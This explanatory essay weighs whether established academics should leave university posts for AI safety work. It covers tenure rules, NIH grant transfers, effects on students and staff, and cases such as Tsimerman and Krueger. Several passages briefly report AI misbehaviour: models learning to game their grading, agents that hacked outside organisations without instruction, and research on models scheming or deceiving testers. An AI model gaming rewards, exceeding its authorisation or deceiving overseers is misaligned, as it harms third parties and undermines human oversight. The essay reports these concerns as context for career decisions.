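# Leaving an established research career for AI safety: the risks, and how far the move can be undone

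## What an established researcher would give up

AI safety is research meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and it includes alignment, the work of getting such systems to pursue what people intend. The field is young, and many of its researchers trained in something else, such as physics, biology or law. A new graduate gives up little by making that switch, but a scientist with a faculty post gives up a position that took ten or fifteen years to build. People who advise on the choice disagree sharply. Some say to leave now, some say to do the work from inside the university, and some think most such moves aren't worth the risk. How much the scientist stands to lose depends a great deal on the discipline and the year they leave.

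### How the career builds up

In the United States, a scientist with a doctorate usually spends some years as a postdoc (a temporary researcher under a senior scientist) and then competes for a tenure-track post, a probationary faculty job. The common rules go back to the *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, agreed between the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and an association of colleges. Probation should last no more than seven years, and the university has to decide on tenure at least twelve months before probation ends. The decision therefore normally comes by the end of the sixth year, and a scientist who is turned down has one final year in the job. Tenure is a permanent post that the university can end only for adequate cause or in a genuine financial emergency.

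In the laboratory sciences, professors also have to raise most of the money for their research, including the salaries of their students, postdocs and technicians. *Suggestions on leading an academic research laboratory group* compares running a lab to managing a small business. The money comes from grants, and the main one in American biomedicine is the R01, from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research funder. Tham (2023), in *Science, interrupted*, notes that scientists generally regard an R01 as necessary for an independent lab. It runs for four or five years, and scientists typically apply to renew it one to two years before it ends, so the results needed to renew a five-year grant have to exist by year three or four. A researcher who leaves for one of those years loses a quarter or a third of the evidence for renewal. The usual protection is to hold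 several grants with staggered end dates.

Students are part of this machinery in some fields and not in others. *On the shoulders of students?* (2011) cites a finding by Kyvik and Smeby that academics who supervised students on projects close to their own research published more, but only in the natural and medical sciences. In the social sciences and humanities the effect was absent. (Productive scientists may simply attract more students, so this is weak evidence about cause.)

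### What lasts and what decays

Tenure does not weaken over time, but a researcher who resigns loses it immediately and cannot carry it to another university. Researchers can keep tenure while working elsewhere only if their university agrees to a leave of absence. Time on the tenure track is a little more portable. The AAUP counts full-time service at every university towards the seven-year maximum for probation, but if someone has already served more than three years, a new employer can agree with them in writing to a new probation of up to four years. Years at an AI company are not university service, so on a plain reading they don't count towards the seven years. They also add nothing to the researcher's record in their home field.

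NIH usually awards a grant to the university, not to the scientist. Under NIH's *8.1.2 Prior Approval Requirements*, the university needs permission if the named lead will be away for three months or more, or will cut their time on the project by a quarter or more (from 40% of working hours to 30%, in NIH's example). Small cuts are added together. The university can propose a replacement, but NIH may suspend or terminate the grant if it finds the replacement unacceptable.

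A scientist who moves to another institution can often take an NIH grant along if the old university agrees to give it up. The grant can then run for the rest of its approved period, with no more money than was already recommended. NIH normally expects the equipment to move too. It skips a new peer review only if the scientist plans no significant change in research objectives and the new institution has suitable facilities. Someone leaving cell biology for AI safety would almost certainly fail the first condition, so their realistic choices are to pass the grant to a colleague or lose it.

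A laboratory can shrink within weeks. Tham used spending records from 31 universities to compare labs whose NIH R01 grant was renewed on time with labs whose renewal arrived more than 30 days late. Among labs with a single R01, those with late renewals spent 96% less than the others in their worst month and paid about 87% fewer people in the month after the grant expired. They took roughly nine months to catch up. Labs with more than one R01 kept their spending steady, though they too paid about 22% fewer people. These figures cover only NIH money, so some of the missing staff may have stayed on university funds, and Tham detected no effect on publications. However, every lab in the sample eventually got its renewal, whereas a lab whose head has left for good would not recover.

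*Life at the replication fork* (McHenry, 2024) is a biochemist's first-hand account of a slower closure. McHenry arrived at the University of Colorado at Boulder with six grants and ten years later had none. The lab relied on specialised staff, including an operator for a 250-litre fermentor, and could not easily be made smaller. McHenry agreed to retire within five years and took a pay cut, and the university put the savings into the lab, which kept two professional staff in work until the last three doctoral students graduated. One of the two gave away thousands of vials of reagents to seven laboratories in four countries. An experimental system that a lab member had laboriously built was never used for the next project planned for it. Giving away the materials did not preserve the working combination of people, materials and half-finished ideas.

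It is harder to estimate how quickly hands-on technique and reputation fade. By the end, McHenry was walking past equipment he had used when he was "more involved in hands-on research". This is typical of senior experimentalists, who already rely on their staff for much of their technique and lose it when the staff leave. A postdoc could relearn it at the bench, but a professor who returned without a lab would have nowhere to do so. Researchers who leave keep their published papers, but over time they no longer have recent results or referees who know their latest work. That presumably happens faster in a field where methods change every few years than in pure mathematics.

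### What students and staff are owed

Professors have few formal duties when they resign. Syracuse University's *2.14 Termination of Appointment by the Faculty Member* lets them leave at the end of an academic year if they give written notice by 15 May or within 30 days of receiving the next year's terms, whichever is later, and they can ask for a waiver. Washburn University's *Professional ethics* reprints a professional code under which professors considering leaving should recognise the effect on their institution's programme and give due notice. Neither text requires professors to stay until their students finish.

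The heavier obligation is a moral one to particular people, such as a doctoral student three years in whose topic, committee and methods were chosen around one adviser. The policy of a pharmacy-school doctoral programme at UW–Madison (2024) is fairly generous compared with a rule that only requires notice. The departing adviser can keep supervising for a year, with extensions on approval, or stay on as a co-adviser from elsewhere. The student can follow the adviser to a new university, or find a new adviser without necessarily restarting the thesis. The programme honours its funding promise in every case. But the student loses the option of following the adviser if the adviser joins an AI company or a government institute.

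*Doctoral “orphans”*, by Wisker and Robinson, describes how losing a supervisor affected students' academic identity, confidence and progress. It concentrated on students who went on to complete their doctorates, so the worst outcomes are probably missing. Not every later dropout can be blamed on the supervisor's departure, since 40–60% of engineering doctoral students leave without the degree anyway, depending on the discipline, according to *Persistence Pathways* (2025). But a group with that much attrition is poorly placed to cope with losing a supervisor.

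Postdocs and technicians have less protection than students. A university grants administrator whom Tham interviewed said that when a lab runs short of money, graduate students may find a new mentor or teach, while postdocs would have to find a new job. A departing professor who takes this seriously will tell postdocs and technicians at least a year ahead, well before any rule requires notice, and will choose a leaving date that takes their contracts into account.

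### Where people go, and who pays

According to *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, most technical safety work is done at AI companies, universities and independent nonprofits. A scientist who leaves a university therefore usually joins a company's safety team, joins a nonprofit or government institute, or works alone on grants.

A company pays its safety team out of revenue and investors' money, and the pay is high. 80,000 Hours gives a median of $222,000 for software engineers in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2020, and thinks AI roles often pay more. Safety jobs at companies typically have no end date, but they don't come with tenure. They last as long as the company wants a safety team of that size doing that kind of work.

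Nonprofits depend mostly on donations, and one donor is especially large. Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, made more than $150 million in technical AI safety grants in 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page from the research training programme MATS. Its separate call for field-building projects often provides multi-year support, with an average grant of around $300,000, according to UC Santa Cruz's summary, *Open call*. A nonprofit salary therefore depends on the employer's funding being renewed, much as a technician's does in a biology lab.

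Governments fund a few institutes, the largest of which is Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute, it advertised posts of 12 to 24 months as temporary jobs, loans or secondments. A loan or secondment suits a scientist who wants to go back, because they stay employed by their home institution. For a 2026 opening, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, the institute offered £65,000 to £145,000 and asked for at least nine working days a fortnight, which rules out keeping a half-time university job. Candidates also need security vetting, which normally requires five years of residence in Britain, or around ten for the higher level.

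Independent researchers rely on transition grants, which support individuals while they change careers. Most of the examples in Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* are short, such as six months for a recent physics PhD to study machine learning or three months for a management consultant to explore options. The example for an established academic is longer, a one-year sabbatical for a professor in a technical field. When the grant ends, the researcher needs a job or another grant.

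### Risk, irreversibility and the degrees of return

Risk is the chance that a move turns out badly, and irreversibility is being unable to undo it. A move that is less likely to fail can still have a larger expected loss if it is harder to undo. As an invented example, suppose two scientists each hold a position worth 100. One takes a year's trial elsewhere while the post is held open. The trial has a 60% chance of disappointing, and the scientist would lose 10 in momentum by coming back, so the expected loss from failure is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The other resigns for a job with only a 20% chance of going wrong, but could then recover just 30 of the 100, so the expected loss is 0.2 × 70 = 14, more than twice as much.

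This sum leaves out some losses because they don't depend on chance. If the lab closes and the students change advisers, the researcher loses them even if the new career goes well.

"Going back" can also mean quite different things:

- returning to the same post at the same university;
- returning to the same rank somewhere else;
- returning to the home field at a lower rank, for instance as a staff scientist in another person's lab;
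- finding some other good job, such as one in industry.

The options near the top of the list tend to expire first. Resigning ends the claim to the old post at once, while a trained scientist can probably find decent work of some kind for decades. Someone who calls a move reversible may have any of these options in mind, and they differ greatly in their financial and personal consequences.

### Two cases

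A hypothetical biologist is in her fourth year on the tenure track. Her only R01 grant began in year two and runs to the end of year six. It pays for a third-year doctoral student, a postdoc and a technician. Including her, the lab has four people, the median for a one-R01 lab in Tham's sample. Her renewal application is due in year five and her tenure decision in year six, so if she leaves now, she leaves just before the two decisions she has spent her first four years working towards. If she stayed two more years, she would either get tenure or lose the post anyway.

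If she resigns, her university can look for someone to take over the grant, but a young lab built around one person's idea rarely has an obvious successor. The student has perhaps two or three years left and will probably need a new adviser, and the postdoc will need a new job. The freezer stocks can go to friends. She may not find a new post immediately, since the British institute asks for hands-on work with biological machine-learning models and a bench biologist may have none. One of Coefficient Giving's examples is four months of support for a computational biologist changing topic. If she later wants to return, her old post will be gone. A new university could offer her the same rank with up to four more years of probation, but she would need fresh data and a new team, and each year away would make her case harder to argue. She could still get a job as a staff scientist after a longer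 absence, and a job in biotech after an even longer one.

A tenured mathematician with two doctoral students, a National Science Foundation grant for summer pay and travel, and no laboratory could keep almost everything he has through a year or two away, though he would keep tenure only if he did not resign. The foundation can move such a grant by deducting the remaining funds and re-establishing them under a new number at his next institution, as Virginia State University's *Project Transfers* describes. If he gave the grant up instead, no technician would lose a salary. He could advise his students by video call and keep up with his subject in the evenings.

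His risk may be higher than hers, though. 80,000 Hours thinks very strong mathematicians will probably suit theoretical alignment research, but warns that there are fewer theoretical jobs, and as of 2023 it could name only a handful of employers. If he resigned and found nothing lasting, he would be competing for a senior post in a small market, and under the AAUP's rules, the university that hired him could put him back on probation for up to four years.

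## The case for leaving now

People who urge scientists to leave for AI safety rarely deny that the move can mean losing a grant or a post. They argue that advanced AI may become dangerous within years, that few people are working to prevent this, and that some of the work can happen only inside AI companies or dedicated institutes. They consider the loss of one career small compared with the harm that the work might avert.

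### The argument

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (*'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia, 2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, said at the same event that nobody knows how to keep superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under control. If Christiano is right, a scientist who spends six years earning tenure before moving to AI safety will arrive too late.

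Early recruits to a small field can usually add more than late recruits to a crowded one, so the case for leaving now depends partly on how few people work on AI safety. 80,000 Hours estimated in 2022 that about 400 people worldwide were working directly on preventing an existential catastrophe from AI, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad. The number must be much higher now, given how much Coefficient Giving alone spends on the field. But 80,000 Hours calls the field highly neglected, and its guide recommends technical safety research as possibly the best career for people who suit it. It also warns that solutions may be very hard to find and that well-meant research can do harm.

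The premise about companies rests mostly on access. Outsiders can study models that anyone can download, but the leading companies keep their strongest models and training details private. Jacob Tsimerman, a Toronto mathematician who joined OpenAI in 2026, told the Toronto Star that the best place for him to work on safety is inside a machine-learning lab (reported in BetaKit, 2026, *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*).

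How the stakes compare depends on how much one researcher's remaining career would lower the chance of human extinction, which nobody can measure. If it lowers the chance by one in a billion, it saves eight lives on average, counting only the roughly eight billion people alive today, and not many scientific careers can match that. If it lowers the chance by one in a trillion, it saves less than a hundredth of a life, and ordinary medical research easily does better. The work could even raise the risk, if it helps a company build dangerous systems faster.

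### Jacob Tsimerman

Tsimerman was 38 when he won the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, on 23 July 2026. The award was partly for helping to prove the André–Oort conjecture, a problem linking arithmetic and geometry that he had taken up as a doctoral student. He was the youngest person to become a full professor in his department, according to the University of Toronto's *'Nobel Prize of mathematics'*. After the ceremony he announced that he was starting a job at OpenAI, a decision that *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* (Cohen, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, called "both shocking and not at all surprising".

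Tsimerman had been moving that way for some time. In 2025 he and Andrew Critch wrote a paper classifying the ways AI could kill all or nearly all of humanity, which he lists on his university homepage above his papers in pure mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he had also stopped taking graduate students because he feared preparing them for careers that might not exist. In Cohen's narrower version, he turned away only students who weren't engaging with AI. So by the time he left, he had cut back on one of the obligations that make leaving hard.

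Tsimerman's reasons combine alarm about AI with a view of what mathematicians are good at. "We don't have the right ideas yet to make a safe superintelligence," he said in Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, and he thinks mathematicians are unusually comfortable working where nobody knows the answers. He wants to work out what a neural network has learned from the numbers inside it. He also hopes for proofs that complex systems of AI agents won't act in unintended ways. Such proofs would be stronger than ordinary testing, which covers only the situations somebody thought to try. In a November opinion piece, *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (2026), he calls mathematics critical to understanding the theoretical foundations of a technology.

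Journalists disagree about whether he resigned. BetaKit wrote that he "is leaving the university", and mathbabe's *AI Skeptics* (2026), a blog post announcing a podcast with him, mentions his decision to leave his professorship. Cohen wrote that he is taking a leave. Six weeks later, Hemmadi (2026) wrote the same in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*. The podcast TOE (2026) introduced an August interview by saying he was leaving academia "temporarily". BetaKit's article links to a Toronto Star story whose web address includes the words "taking a leave", and Be Giant still called him a Toronto professor in September. He is almost certainly on leave, and BetaKit probably just shortened the story. None of these reports gives the length of the leave or the terms on which he can return.

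In September 2026 Tsimerman also co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), where he is scientific director. He apparently holds this position while on leave from his professorship and working as a safety researcher at OpenAI. Hemmadi reports that MAISI has an initial $10 million from Coefficient Giving and will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with people who develop the most advanced models. The first full research semester starts in January 2027. MAISI is not part of any university or company, and it will publish through lecture notes and blogs when peer review would be too slow. Neither Hemmadi nor Be Giant explains how Tsimerman will divide his time between MAISI and OpenAI.

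Scientific American's *The summer AI ate math* reports that many mathematicians saw his choice as a betrayal, and that some thought awarding him the medal had been a mistake, since it is meant to free young mathematicians for a lifetime of research. One professor told Coda Story off the record that it was "a dick move". Luca Ambrogioni, who works on machine learning, compared the move to hiring the footballer Lionel Messi as a project manager.

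Other critics objected to what he was telling young people. Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University, said that a Fields medallist who predicts the end of human mathematicians is "guaranteed to discourage people from going into mathematics". Tsimerman replied that he wanted to break a taboo on saying "true-but-scary things". That is a good answer if his predictions are right, but if they are wrong, some students will have given up mathematics because of a mistaken forecast.

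The criticism that he is naive to think he can change OpenAI from inside matters more here, because it challenges the premise that safety work belongs in companies. A researcher on the staff can study the newest models but usually can't decide whether the company releases them, and the company gains prestige from employing a Fields medallist either way. MAISI partly answers this criticism, since mathematicians can join its programme without joining a company. But it also weakens the case for resigning, because a professor who can learn the subject and meet the model developers in one semester may not need to give up a post.

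Tsimerman may also have given up less than a scientist who expects their field to flourish. BetaKit quotes Peter Woit, also at Columbia, as saying that mathematics has no larger award left to win. Tsimerman told Quanta Magazine that when a mathematician is deep in a problem, "you just want to win", and he retired from school competitions after a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He expects AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years, so he expected to enjoy the career he left much less. His worry about AI may still be sincere, and the interview on TOE describes him as grieving over the move.

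### Daniel Murfet

Daniel Murfet left mathematics at the University of Melbourne in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn. He moved about eighteen months before Tsimerman did. AI was much weaker at research mathematics then, so the state of the field is less likely to explain his decision.

Timaeus draws on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed using algebraic geometry. Murfet's original work was close to that field. In a neural network, many different settings of the internal numbers produce the same behaviour. The theory studies the shape formed by those settings, including the corners and crossings that mathematicians call singularities. For a model trained on n examples, each kind of solution has a score of roughly nL + λ log n, where lower is better, L is the average error and λ measures complexity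 using the shape near that solution. A crude solution with a small λ scores best when there are few examples, but as n grows, a more accurate solution with a larger λ can replace it, sometimes abruptly. Researchers who could detect such changes during training might learn what a network is learning before anyone relies on it.

The reasoning behind this work appears in the announcement of a two-month programme on the mathematics of AI safety, which Murfet organised in Sydney in late 2025 with Susan Wei and Geordie Williamson. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus period* argues that people have a limited understanding of what neural networks do and how they learn, which makes it difficult to judge the risks of adopting AI rapidly across the economy. This is the organisers' shared rationale, not Murfet's own account of why he left Melbourne. It is milder than Tsimerman's case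 because it does not depend on a forecast of extinction or of any particular date.

The programme also shows that Murfet kept working with university mathematicians after he left. Williamson, his co-organiser, has written papers with AI companies, but he told Scientific American that Tsimerman's departure from research was "sad" and felt like "a harbinger of things to come". Evidently a person can think the safety work is worthwhile and still regret what mathematics loses when someone leaves to do it.

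### How near is the danger?

The two men's decisions show that informed people take the danger seriously, but they are not otherwise evidence about timing. The speed of AI progress is better evidence. In May 2026 OpenAI announced an AI disproof of the unit distance conjecture, a result good enough for a top mathematics journal. By September AI models had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward, and the first to be solved in about twenty years. There is also evidence that AI systems do things nobody asked for. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had hacked outside organisations without explicit instructions to do so.

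Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Proofs are among the easiest answers to check, so mathematicians may be seeing AI where it performs best and expecting equally fast progress elsewhere.

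Their disagreement with Christiano affects what a scientist should do as well as when. They call societal resilience, the ability to withstand AI's harms, the most neglected defence. A biologist who agreed might do more good by improving the detection of new diseases from a university lab than by joining an AI company. But they also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this would end in superintelligence. If automation did greatly speed up AI progress, a timetable like Christiano's would be easier to believe.

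A small calculation shows how much depends on when the upheaval comes. Suppose a scientist has 20 working years left, needs one of them to retrain, and could never return to the old field after resigning. Suppose also that the upheaval, whether a catastrophe or a complete change in how research works, makes both the old career and the new one worthless.

| Upheaval arrives in | Home-field years lost by leaving now | Years of safety work if leaving now | Years of safety work if leaving in two years |
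| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 years | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| 30 years | 20 | 19 | 17 |

A scientist with 20 years of career left who expects upheaval in three years should count the lost career as 3 years, not 20, a discount of 85%. With upheaval ten years away, the discount is 50%, and with upheaval thirty years away there is none. The dates needn't be exact. If the upheaval has the same chance of arriving each year until it comes, and the average wait is T years, the expected loss is T(1 − e^(−20/T)), or about 3.0, 8.6 and 14.6 years for average waits of 3, 10 and 30 years.

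But a short deadline also leaves less time for safety work. If upheaval comes in three years, the scientist gives up three years in the home field for two years of safety work, a worse ratio than giving up twenty for nineteen. The scientist gives up less in total, but the move is no more worthwhile unless a year of safety work just before the upheaval is worth much more than an ordinary year. It may well be, because that is when companies would be building the dangerous systems. But two years is also very little time for a newcomer to become useful.

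Urgency is most persuasive as an argument against waiting. A two-year delay eliminates the whole contribution if upheaval comes in three years, but only about a fifth of it if upheaval comes in ten, and a tenth if it comes in thirty. On either of the longer timelines, a biologist two years from a tenure decision could wait for the decision and give up relatively little.

### Living in the quiet futures

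The obvious objection is that the upheaval may not come, and the scientist would still have given up their career. Suppose a scientist with 20 years left in their career gives even odds to upheaval in three years and to none before they retire. The expected loss from resigning is half of 3 plus half of 20, or 11.5 years, and 10 of those come from the case without upheaval. The chance of upheaval lowers the expected loss, but if none comes, the scientist is perhaps 45, with no tenure and no lab.

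If nothing terrible happens, people who favour leaving can reply that safety work may be part of the reason. They can also say that people who understand AI will still be needed if it develops slowly, so the new career needn't end when the early forecasts fail. The first point is fair but would be impossible to check, and the second depends on whether anyone will still be paying for the work.

A more practical reply is to limit the loss in advance. If the same scientist takes three years of leave and can then return to the old post, the loss is about 3 years in either future, compared with an expected 11.5 years for resigning. This comparison ignores lost momentum, which matters a lot for a laboratory scientist. Tsimerman, who is among the most alarmed people in the debate, appears to have made an arrangement of this kind. Someone who can't get leave has to decide whether they could bear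 the quiet future, and they can't settle that by relying on someone else's estimate of the danger.

### Why a medallist is a poor guide for an assistant professor

Tsimerman's move was unusually safe. If Toronto didn't take him back, other universities would surely compete for him. He had no laboratory to close. OpenAI wanted him, and within weeks of the medal he announced an institute backed by $10 million. An assistant professor in another field can't infer from this that a company would hire them, a funder would support them or their department would hold their job. Murfet is a closer comparison, but he too went straight to a senior post at an organisation whose research suited his training.

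Naomi Sweeting, a new assistant professor of mathematics at MIT, told Scientific American that AI is exposing a "class divide" between excited people "at the very top" and a large group with less job security who are worried. She was talking about AI in mathematics, but leaving a research career divides people in much the same way, since those with the strongest reputations can most easily come back. We can also learn almost nothing from the well-known cases about how often people who leave end up without a job in either field, because newspapers profile a Fields medallist who joins OpenAI but not an assistant professor who resigns in the same month, lives on a six-month grant and then can't find work.

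## The case for keeping a university post

Researchers can also change subject without changing employer. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, argued for this in *AI x-risk reduction* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), a forum post explaining why he took a tenure-track job at Cambridge instead of joining an AI company. He posted it by March 2021 as capybaralet, which his forum profile lists as his former username.

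Krueger thinks most people could easily achieve more by influencing others than by doing their own research, and that professors are better placed to have that influence. He accepts that companies offer more resources and fewer non-research duties, and that their staff may influence how the companies build and release dangerous systems.

Part of that influence comes from training students. Krueger guesses that an academic can produce about ten new researchers in five years, and someone in industry about three. He expects this to compound, which requires the new researchers to train others. If they all did so at the same rates, the academic would have added 120 people to the field after ten years and the industry researcher 15. But most doctoral students never become professors. If one in ten does and the other nine train nobody, the academic's total falls to 30. That is still twice the industry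 total, which optimistically assumes that every new researcher trains others. These figures rest on guesses, though, and some of the academic's students would have gone into safety anyway.

One commenter on the post expected the field to grow more through good research that opens new problems than through mentoring, partly because students can get mentoring from ordinary doctoral programmes. A biologist or mathematician would also start well behind Krueger, whose students came to him for machine learning. A supervisor can't easily redirect a third-year student from cell biology to AI, so a professor from another field might need several years to build a group that works on safety.

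Krueger also argues that a university is a better "bully pulpit" than a company. He says a tenure-track job at a top-20 university carries more status than a research job at a company, and that many academics regard employees of big technology companies as sell-outs or shills. Companies don't support many kinds of outspoken advocacy, and they are unlikely to back rules that threaten their main business. The same commenter found this the most persuasive part of the post. This argument matters most to someone who, like Krueger, thinks radical government action is probably necessary, and less to a researcher who expects a technical solution.

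### How soon, and at which university

Krueger's recommendation depends on when transformative AI arrives. He thinks academia starts to look clearly better than industry if transformative AI is more than five to ten years away, so someone would have to be quite confident in a very short timeline to prefer industry. He agreed with a commenter that the threshold is more like 10 to 15 years for someone who hasn't started a doctorate. He also thought that humanity's chances were poor if AI came very soon, and that it might make sense to plan for slower futures, where people have more influence over the outcome.

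The university's ranking matters too. Krueger's cut-off was somewhere between the top 50 and the top 100 in the world, and he was prepared to move anywhere. He would have reconsidered academia if he couldn't have got into the top 100. He conceded that a researcher inside the project that eventually builds transformative AI would have more influence than a professor outside it, though it is hard to know in advance which project that will be. He also made an exception for people with a clear research agenda who have good reason to think that it would substantially reduce the risk and that nobody else would push it as far. They have a strong case for going wherever they can do that research best.

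His personal reasons apply less well to other people. He doesn't like coding much or having a boss, and he has more ideas than he could pursue alone. For a bench scientist who loves experiments and dreads managing people, the same considerations might favor leaving.

The condition about timing is now close to failing, by Krueger's own estimate. He later told Canada's parliament that superintelligent AI is about five years away if nobody acts, which is the bottom of his range for someone starting a faculty job and much too soon for someone starting a doctorate. An established professor is in a better position because the slowest part of an academic career is already over. They have the title, even if they don't yet have students who know about AI.

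### What Krueger did next

At Cambridge, Krueger built the kind of group he had described. *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*, a summary of an interview with him, says he had seven doctoral students and tried to let them drive their own research. In the interview he doubted that anyone could make alignment reliable enough to rule out catastrophe. He thought people would eventually have to agree not to build or release certain systems, and that this would need support from many academics who were not yet convinced.

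In 2023 he was a research director on the founding team of Britain's AI Security Institute. He also initiated a public statement, signed by Hinton and hundreds of other AI researchers, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He moved to the University of Montreal in 2024. In *AI is not inevitable* (2025) he announced Evitable, a nonprofit that campaigns to stop the race to build superintelligence. He is on leave from his faculty job for 2026 and is not taking new students.

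Krueger, who put mentoring first on his list, has stopped recruiting people to mentor, at least for now. Evitable's fundraising page also says that most current AI safety work is unlikely to be enough if alignment turns out to be hard, which makes training more people to do that work look less valuable. But Krueger hasn't joined a company, and he still uses his academic standing when he speaks publicly. Evitable lists his credentials as its founder among the three things that distinguish it from similar groups. *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) introduced him as a Montreal-based AI researcher when it reported his warning that an industry slowdown would not go far enough. He addressed Canada's parliament as a professor of machine learning.

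Being heard by legislators does not guarantee influence, however. Krueger told the parliamentarians that he had been talking about extinction for over a decade and that the world was still not taking the necessary steps. A professor from another field would also have authority on fewer questions. Legislators would have good reason to listen to a virologist on whether AI could help someone make a pathogen, but less reason to prefer that virologist's opinion on alignment to anyone else's.

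### Freedom from companies and from donors

A professor can publish without asking an employer's communications team. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind began restricting what their staff could publish around 2022, as they turned their research into products. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers and commented mostly on how a paper would look rather than whether it was right. The employee said this affected which projects people were willing to start. Discouraging projects may do more damage than blocking finished papers, because nobody outside the company can tell which research was never started.

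Miles Brundage gave similar reasons for leaving a job advising OpenAI's executives and board. He says in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he wanted more freedom to publish and more independence. But he planned to work at a nonprofit, where researchers can usually criticise AI companies as freely as professors can.

According to Transformer, the nonprofits lack distance from one another. Much of the safety field developed outside universities, with its own training programmes and online forums and a small circle of donors. Many of its researchers live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, and they often share offices, friends and partners with people at AI companies. Transformer concedes that this makes work faster, because people don't have to vet colleagues they already know, and discussion on the forums is often quick and detailed. However, the field gave up some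 outside scrutiny, and with it some of the public trust that scientists get from their institutions.

Transformer gives examples of what can go wrong. One comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internal parts. Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to the field "reinvent" existing methods because they don't engage with academic conferences. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, calls the enthusiasm for the field misguided and attributes it partly to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Another group of researchers worries that studies of "scheming" by AI systems may repeat the mistakes of scientists who tried to teach apes language fifty years ago and saw what they hoped to see.

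None of this proves that universities would have done better. Academic fields also have fashions and cliques, and Transformer acknowledges that reviewers in computer science increasingly leave their reviewing to ChatGPT. But Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the largest donor in the circle Transformer criticises, so it has little obvious incentive to exaggerate the problem.

Probably the best argument for a scientist from another field to stay in their university post is that it keeps them independent of the safety field. A statistician or neuroscientist who stays in their department still talks to people who have never heard of the field's favourite ideas, and may notice when someone has rediscovered a decades-old method. If the university pays their salary, they can also tell a donor that its favourite research programme is a dead end without risking their income.

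### Speed, computing power and teaching

Professors can share their research quickly by posting a preprint online on the day they finish it, as most machine-learning researchers already do, and sending it for peer review afterwards. This partly answers the argument that universities are too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. That delay is a bigger problem for professors' students, who need publications that a hiring committee will recognise.

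Computing power is harder to replace, and no university can match the sums that large technology companies spend on AI. According to Transformer, training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Schneier reports in *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on AI in 2025 and were likely to spend $650 billion in 2026. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years.

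A commenter told Krueger that many people thought almost all the important recent work in language processing had come from industry. Safety-minded professors in that area, the commenter said, might therefore find that their own research mattered little and that they were useful only for sending graduates to companies. Krueger replied that academics can form partnerships with companies or lobby for government money. He was also more optimistic than most people about experiments on small models, and suggested that scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance changes with its size, could help extend the results to large ones.

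These replies are convincing for some research but not all. A mathematician working on a theory of how networks learn needs few chips. Someone who wants to know whether a company's newest unreleased model deceives its testers needs access to that model, and experiments on a smaller one can't fully replace it. Joining a company doesn't guarantee access either, since Transformer found that some employees report having little more access than academics. Rowan Zellers nevertheless turned down every faculty offer and joined OpenAI. *Why I chose OpenAI over academia* gives two main reasons: OpenAI seemed the best place to pursue the research, and San Francisco was a good city for Zellers and their partner to live and work in.

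If teaching and committees take two days of a professor's week, and existing students and grants in the home field take another two, one day is left for AI safety. A year at a company would then provide as much research time as five years at the university. On a three-year timeline, this is a nearly decisive reason to leave the post unless the professor can drop other duties. On a longer timeline, the teaching may be valuable in itself. Krueger thinks it could have a significant effect that is hard to measure, and a professor who offers a course on AI safety may recruit students who would never have applied to a specialised programme.

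Universities also face competition in training researchers. According to Transformer, applications to the MATS training programme rose about twentyfold in three years, and the programme is now nearly as selective as Harvard. With so many people trying to enter the field, it may be short of experienced supervisors, which would favour staying in a university post. Or it may be short of jobs for the people they train, in which case training ten more researchers would be less useful than Krueger assumed.

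### Before and after tenure

Krueger told Canada's parliament that for most of his time in AI, researchers feared for their careers if they talked about human extinction. Attitudes have changed, at least in computer science. Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, told Transformer that safety is now a "super, super hot topic" and that academia has plenty of interested students. This change helps less in a biology or physics department, where a tenure committee will normally ask senior people in the discipline to assess a candidate's work. They may not know how to judge a paper on neural networks.

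The argument is therefore much weaker for an assistant professor. Henley, who has worked in universities, startups and large companies, recalls "supreme freedom" as tenure-track faculty, provided that he met expectations on funding, publications and service. Those conditions make it difficult to change subject. Someone who spends two of their first six years on AI safety has only four years of work in their original field to show the tenure committee, while their competitors have six. If the committee turns them down, they lose their salary, students and public platform within about a year.

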